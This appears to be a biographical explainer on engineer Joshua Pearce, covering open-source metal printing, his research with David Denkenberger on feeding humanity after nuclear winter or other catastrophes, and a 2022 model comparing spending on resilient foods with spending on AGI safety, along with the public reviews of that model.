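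Commercial metal printers then cost more than half a million dollars, but they were much more precise, as Pearce acknowledged in Scientific American's *New 3-D Metal Printer Is Open Source and Affordable*. His team had printed nothing more intricate than a sprocket. Someone also had to watch the gap between the welder and the object during printing and correct the speed or layer height if the gap changed. The team's machine made metal printing affordable for some simple jobs, but it couldn't replace a commercial printer. In Michigan Tech's *Scientists Build a Low-Cost, Open-Source 3D Metal Printer*, Pearce recommended it for workshops and skilled amateurs, and admitted he had lost some sleep over the possibility that people would print guns.

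### Catching faults with AI

By 2021 Pearce was using AI and computer vision to tackle failed prints, and he told Western News that this research would "hopefully crush that problem". In such systems, a camera monitors the object during printing, and software compares it with the intended shape so that the printer can stop or correct errors. This saves plastic and printing time. But an ordinary camera can't detect weak bonds between layers inside a finished part, so load-bearing parts still need a strength test.

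Such tests matter more as Pearce's hardware work moves into medicine, where a badly made device can injure someone rather than just spoil an experiment. Besides joining the earmold project, he and his group at Western have designed a low-cost walker and a table for fracture surgery.

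## How did he come to work on global catastrophes?

Pearce met Denkenberger when both were undergraduates at Penn State, in an engineering science class taught by Pearce's future adviser, Wronski. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Feeding Everyone in a Global Catastrophe with Dave Denkenberger & Joshua Pearce* (2019), Pearce said that he and Denkenberger got A's on one of the first tests and everybody else failed. The two started doing homework together and went on to collaborate on experiments and theory.

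Published accounts differ on who first thought of studying food after a catastrophe. According to the Nautilus interview *What to Eat After the Apocalypse*, Pearce began to think about the question while working on cheap drinking water for the developing world. ALLFED traces the idea to Denkenberger. In 2011 he read a paper, *Fungi and Sustainability*, which suggested that fungi would rescue the planet after a disaster and perhaps prepare it for some future intelligent species. He wondered whether people could instead survive by eating the mushrooms.

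Pearce's own words in the podcast support ALLFED's version. He said that "Dave had this very interesting idea" and that they approached it as an engineering problem rather than a social one. The drinking-water story is the magazine writer's summary. Both accounts could be true if Pearce was already worried about the subject when Denkenberger suggested a way to study it.

Both men had worked on preventing climate change through alternative energy. Pearce said they came to realise that people can't prevent some disasters, such as a supervolcanic eruption or an asteroid impact, and that governments were not behaving rationally about nuclear war, which people can prevent.

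In the podcast, Denkenberger answered most of the questions about cost and the collapse of civilisation, while Pearce spoke more about electricity, open designs and turning trees into food, though neither man described a formal division of labour. Denkenberger also took on building an organisation, ALLFED, which names him and Ray Taylor, not Pearce, as its founders. Taylor had worked on disaster response as a medic in Madagascar, and he contacted Denkenberger after the book came out.

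Pearce's book helped inspire ALLFED, and he still regularly co-writes with its staff. *Resilient foods for preventing global famine* (García Martínez, Behr and colleagues, 2025), a review meant to update the book, lists ALLFED as an affiliation for the other three authors and only Western for Pearce.

### Five years without a harvest

*Feeding Everyone No Matter What* (Denkenberger and Pearce, 2015) first appeared in 2014. The publisher had given it an ISBN that was already in use and reissued the same text under a new one in July 2015, so sources give both dates. *Feeding everyone* (Denkenberger and Pearce, 2015) is a shorter version of the analysis for the journal *Futures*.

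*Bacterial Slime*, a Michigan Technological University news release about the book, lists the eight scenarios they considered. Five would destroy crops even with normal sunlight: abrupt climate change, a superweed, a super-bacterium, a super-pest and a super-pathogen. The other three would block sunlight: a supervolcano, an asteroid or comet impact, and a nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities rises into the upper atmosphere. Pearce told Nautilus that the darkness would last around five years, so the pair looked for ways to feed everyone for that long.

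García Martínez and colleagues use a ration of 2,100 kcal per person per day, which is about 525 grams of dry food at roughly 4 kcal per gram.

7 billion people × 2,100 kcal × 365 days ≈ 5.4 × 10¹⁵ kcal a year

5.4 × 10¹⁵ kcal ÷ 4 kcal per gram ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁵ grams, or 1.3 billion tonnes a year

Five years would take about 6.7 billion tonnes, or nearly a tonne per person. The world now has more than 8 billion people, which raises the yearly figure to over 1.5 billion tonnes.

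Existing food stocks would last around six months, though Denkenberger warned that they could last only two or three if the disaster came at the wrong point in the farming year. Storing five years of food therefore means building up at least ten times what the world now holds. Pearce said a family would need a store the size of a bedroom. Many families couldn't afford one, and buying on that scale would raise food prices and starve some of the poor before any disaster.

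Relying on existing food stocks would be expensive too. Denkenberger said people would spend about $90 trillion on stored food and only 10% of them would survive. His goal for new foods is about a dollar per dry pound. At that price, five years of food for 7 billion people would cost about $15 trillion.

Denkenberger and Pearce proposed more than ten ways to make food without normal harvests, from raw materials that would still be available:

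- **Wood.** Trees would be dying in the dark anyway. People could fell and chip them and grow mushrooms on the wood, or use enzymes or bacteria to turn the fibre into sugar. Cattle or beetles could eat the partly rotted wood left over from the mushrooms, and people could eat the animals.
- **Leaves.** Workers grind them, squeeze out the liquid and boil it to get a protein concentrate. People can also make tea from pine needles, which Pearce recommends for vitamin C.
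- **Natural gas.** Some bacteria live on methane, the main component of natural gas. People could eat the bacteria or feed them to animals. By 2019 two companies were already making fish food and other animal feed this way.

Pearce has also worked on turning waste plastic into food. This extends the idea behind the gas-eating bacteria, since most plastic comes from oil and gas.

The pair considered temperature drops of 10°C and 20°C. In the colder case, Canada's forests would freeze, so much of the wood would have to come from near the equator. They counted the world's chainsaws and estimated how fast factories could make more. They also asked whether the world had enough ships for fishing, and found that small boats would waste too much time travelling unless they passed their catch to larger ones at sea.

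Timing is the hardest part. Pearce said that most of the main foods would take about a year to reach industrial scale, while stocks would run out after six months at best. Feeding 7 billion people during a six-month gap would take about 670 million tonnes of dry food. The plan was to fill the gap with bacteria, leaves and mushrooms that mature in weeks. Crop leaves are a safer choice than tree leaves. In 2019 Pearce said that nobody had done the studies to show whether people could safely eat concentrate from maple or oak leaves. Those studies would be needed before tree leaves could fill much of the gap.

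Denkenberger and Pearce described their work as an "order of magnitude" analysis, meaning that its figures are accurate to within a factor of about ten. Such an estimate can show that the world has enough wood or gas, since an error of a factor of two hardly matters when there is far more wood than anyone needs. It can't show that factories would open in time, because an error of that size matters a great deal when people have six months of food left.

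Some details have changed since the book. Denkenberger left seaweed out of it after seeing the price of sushi seaweed, but then learned that farmers produce plenty of seaweed at reasonable prices. He later applied growth models to a nuclear winter and found large areas of ocean where one edible species could grow by more than 10% a day. At 10%, a crop doubles in about a week and reaches a thousand times its starting size in ten or eleven weeks, if people can make the ropes it grows on fast enough. García Martínez and colleagues also give more space to familiar methods, such as moving crops to warmer places and building greenhouses. They leave out animals that can't digest plant fibre, which seems to rule out the book's chickens.

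### The obstacles they set aside

Pearce told his university that he and Denkenberger had looked only at whether the food was technically possible, "ignoring all the social issues" that leave millions hungry today. The book has a section on cooperation, which it calls the elephant in the room, but its conclusion that humanity could survive depends on careful planning and global cooperation.

In *Book review*, the blogger Bayesian Investor saw some sense in this choice. He argued that the right political plan depends on how many people the technology could save, since a strategy that saves 95% calls for different politics from one that saves 30%. But he thought the authors had done less research than he expected for a technical book, and he found it disturbing that theirs seemed to be the most expert analysis available.

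Pearce said in 2019 that about 800 million people lacked enough food even though farming was working normally, and that feeding them would be "ridiculously easy" technically. If so, technology isn't what keeps people hungry now, and it might not decide who eats after a disaster. He acknowledged that assuming cooperation was extremely optimistic.

Later research suggests that politics matters even more. García Martínez and colleagues cite models in which the worst nuclear winters destroy up to about 90% of staple crops in the worst year. In an extreme case, the food supply would meet only 15% of people's calorie needs without any adaptation. Diverting animal feed and biofuel crops to people, rationing, managing stocks better and wasting less would together raise that to 51%. None of this requires new food technology, but governments and markets would have to redirect crops almost immediately.

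The maize that the United States turned into fuel in 2022 held enough calories for about 600 million people, but US rules require a fixed volume of biofuel however bad the harvest is. García Martínez and colleagues want rules that relax in a crisis. They also say that keeping international trade going is essential. Argentina, for instance, could feed almost four times its own population in an extreme nuclear winter if it stopped using crops for meat and fuel, but the surplus would help other countries only if Argentina exported it.

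Even with all these measures, 49% of the calories would be missing, or about 650 million tonnes of dry food a year for 7 billion people. The later work therefore supports Denkenberger and Pearce's case for new foods, but it also shows that the amount the world would need depends on the social questions they postponed.

Denkenberger and Pearce answered that preparation makes cooperation more likely. Denkenberger called the work a "peace project", because people have less reason to fight over the remaining food if they know there can be enough for everyone. Pearce appealed to the self-interest of the rich, saying that hungry people would otherwise storm their mansions. Both arguments are plausible, but neither man offered evidence of how governments would behave with six months of food left.

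Denkenberger estimated that preparing would cost around $100 million, covering research, pilot factories, a backup communications system and response plans. He argued that the work must start before a disaster, because testing diets on animals and building pilot plants takes time, however much money is available. The Bayesian Investor reviewer guessed that a few hundred thousand dollars would be well spent, with strongly diminishing returns after that. He had in mind cheap steps, such as teaching people which leaves are poisonous and making sure journalists could find the information in a crisis. He also made a small donation to ALLFED.

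The food plan conflicts somewhat with another of the pair's projects, a study of how many nuclear weapons a rational country would keep. They concluded that a country could fire 100 before the effects harmed its own people, even if every weapon hit its target and nobody fired back. But if a country could feed its people through a nuclear winter, it could fire more weapons before suffering the same harm, and its leaders might fear war less.

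This is a form of moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when the consequences are less severe, and the book has a chapter on it. Denkenberger compared the worry to banning the tools that cut people out of crashed cars because they might encourage reckless driving. Pearce called it "crazy" to think that countries with more than 100 nuclear weapons, which he considers irrational already, would behave worse because fewer of their people would starve. But Denkenberger also said that fear of nuclear winter helped persuade Reagan and Gorbachev to reduce their arsenals, so leaders may respond to such fears. His better argument is that the same food plan would help after a volcanic eruption, which no leader can cause or prevent.

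### The comparison with AI safety

By 2022, people who worried about human extinction were putting far more money into AGI safety than into food. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) compared the two. Pearce was the last of its four authors, and the second, Anders Sandberg, was a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

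They estimated how much of humanity's long-term potential an extra dollar would protect in each field. Because nobody knows the inputs well, they gave each one a range and had a computer draw values from the ranges 32,000 times. The food model had two versions. Denkenberger set the inputs for one, partly from a survey of researchers on global catastrophic risk, and Sandberg set them for the other.

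In the survey version, the average inputs put the chance of a nuclear war between the United States and Russia at about 0.6% a year, or about 12% over 20 years. On the same averages, such a war would destroy 42% of humanity's potential, and about $80 million of preparation would prevent 30% of that loss. Multiplying these percentages gives a rough benefit of 1.5% of humanity's future. For AI, the authors assumed that doubling all the work on AGI safety would prevent only about 3% of the bad outcomes. Much of the advantage for food comes from the difference between 30% and 3%.

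| Which dollar for resilient foods? | Survey-based model | Sandberg's model |
|---|---|---|
| The next dollar | 98% | 99% |
| The 100 millionth dollar | 84% | 93% |

The percentages are the probability, under each model, that a dollar for food does more good than an extra dollar for AGI safety. They cover only the uncertainty the authors built into the models. Denkenberger and colleagues said that doubts about the models and about predicting the far future should lower confidence considerably.

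The survey is weak evidence because only 8 of the 32 researchers replied, and those eight included two of the paper's authors and four people affiliated with ALLFED, groups that may overlap. The two models also differ widely despite their agreement. Respondents thought that a sudden 10% loss of world food production would reduce humanity's long-term potential by 13% on average, while Sandberg's figure was 0.03%.

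*Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes* later became the first paper evaluated by The Unjournal, a project that commissions public reviews of research. Bates, Hanea and Janzwood (2023) gave it overall scores of 40, 80 and 65 out of 100. Alex Bates, a cost-effectiveness analyst and the harshest of the three, thought the paper should have compared food spending with doing nothing, because a mediocre case for food can look excellent beside a poor case for AI safety. He described Sandberg's model as effectively a survey of one person. He also objected that the paper didn't discount future costs and benefits, and Pearce knew well from solar economics how much that choice matters.

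Bates found it "prima facie absurd" that about $86 million could remove some 40% of the impact of a full-scale nuclear war. He concluded that moving money from AI safety to food based on this paper alone would be premature. Anca Hanea, a specialist in uncertainty, questioned why the models treated nuclear war and AI as independent risks. Scott Janzwood, a political scientist, was more favourable but feared that policymakers would mistake a figure such as 84% for an experimental result.

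In *Authors' response to Unjournal evaluations*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2023) replied that they wanted to attract new money for food, not take it from AI safety. They said that Sandberg had not seen the survey model's inputs, and agreed that discounting needed further work. They also conceded that their cost estimate was probably too low and said they had since raised it. In the survey model, the 100 millionth dollar for food did six times as much good on average as a dollar for AGI safety, so a sixfold rise in costs would roughly cancel the advantage.

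Several of the paper's AI inputs are out of date in 2026. The paper put spending on AGI safety at about $10 million a year, and used this to argue that food should get more money in the near term. That figure is now far too low, and the estimate of 500 safety researchers by the time dangerous systems arrive is probably too low as well. The paper also spread the risk over 100 years and cited GPT-3, a language model from 2020, as a sign that AI was becoming more general.

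Correcting these inputs would have opposing effects on the result. With more researchers already in the field, each new one adds less, which favours food. But as the authors pointed out, if AGI arrives soon, food preparations have less time to prove useful, because AGI might either destroy humanity or provide better ways to survive a famine. Finding out which effect is larger would require rerunning the model with current figures. Until then, the 84% and 98% are based on the assumptions of 2022.

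The same four authors had already made a similar comparison for disasters that shut down electricity and industry, such as an extreme solar storm, a cyberattack or a severe pandemic. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) proposed remedies including instructions for making hand tools and a $5 million shortwave radio network. Ten large stations would send messages across oceans to 4,000 receivers, placed so that 80% of the world's people would live within a day's walk of one.

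Both models gave at least a 99% chance that the next dollar would do more good if spent on these preparations than on AGI safety. For the 30 millionth dollar, the chance was 88% in the first model, which relied partly on a poll of a conference audience, but only 50% in Sandberg's. In a preprint of the paper, Denkenberger and colleagues wrote that AGI safety is more important and should get more money in total. This is consistent with their results, because the first dollars spent on a neglected problem can do an unusual amount of good even if a larger problem deserves more money overall.

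Pearce's work on the dangers of AI consists of joint papers like these, and he did not set the inputs for either model in the 2022 comparison. In the 2019 podcast, it was Denkenberger who brought up AI, warning that a traumatised society might build worse values into it. The 2025 review that Pearce co-wrote treats AI mainly as a possible cause of the disasters he studies, because it could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, or make an accidental nuclear war more likely.
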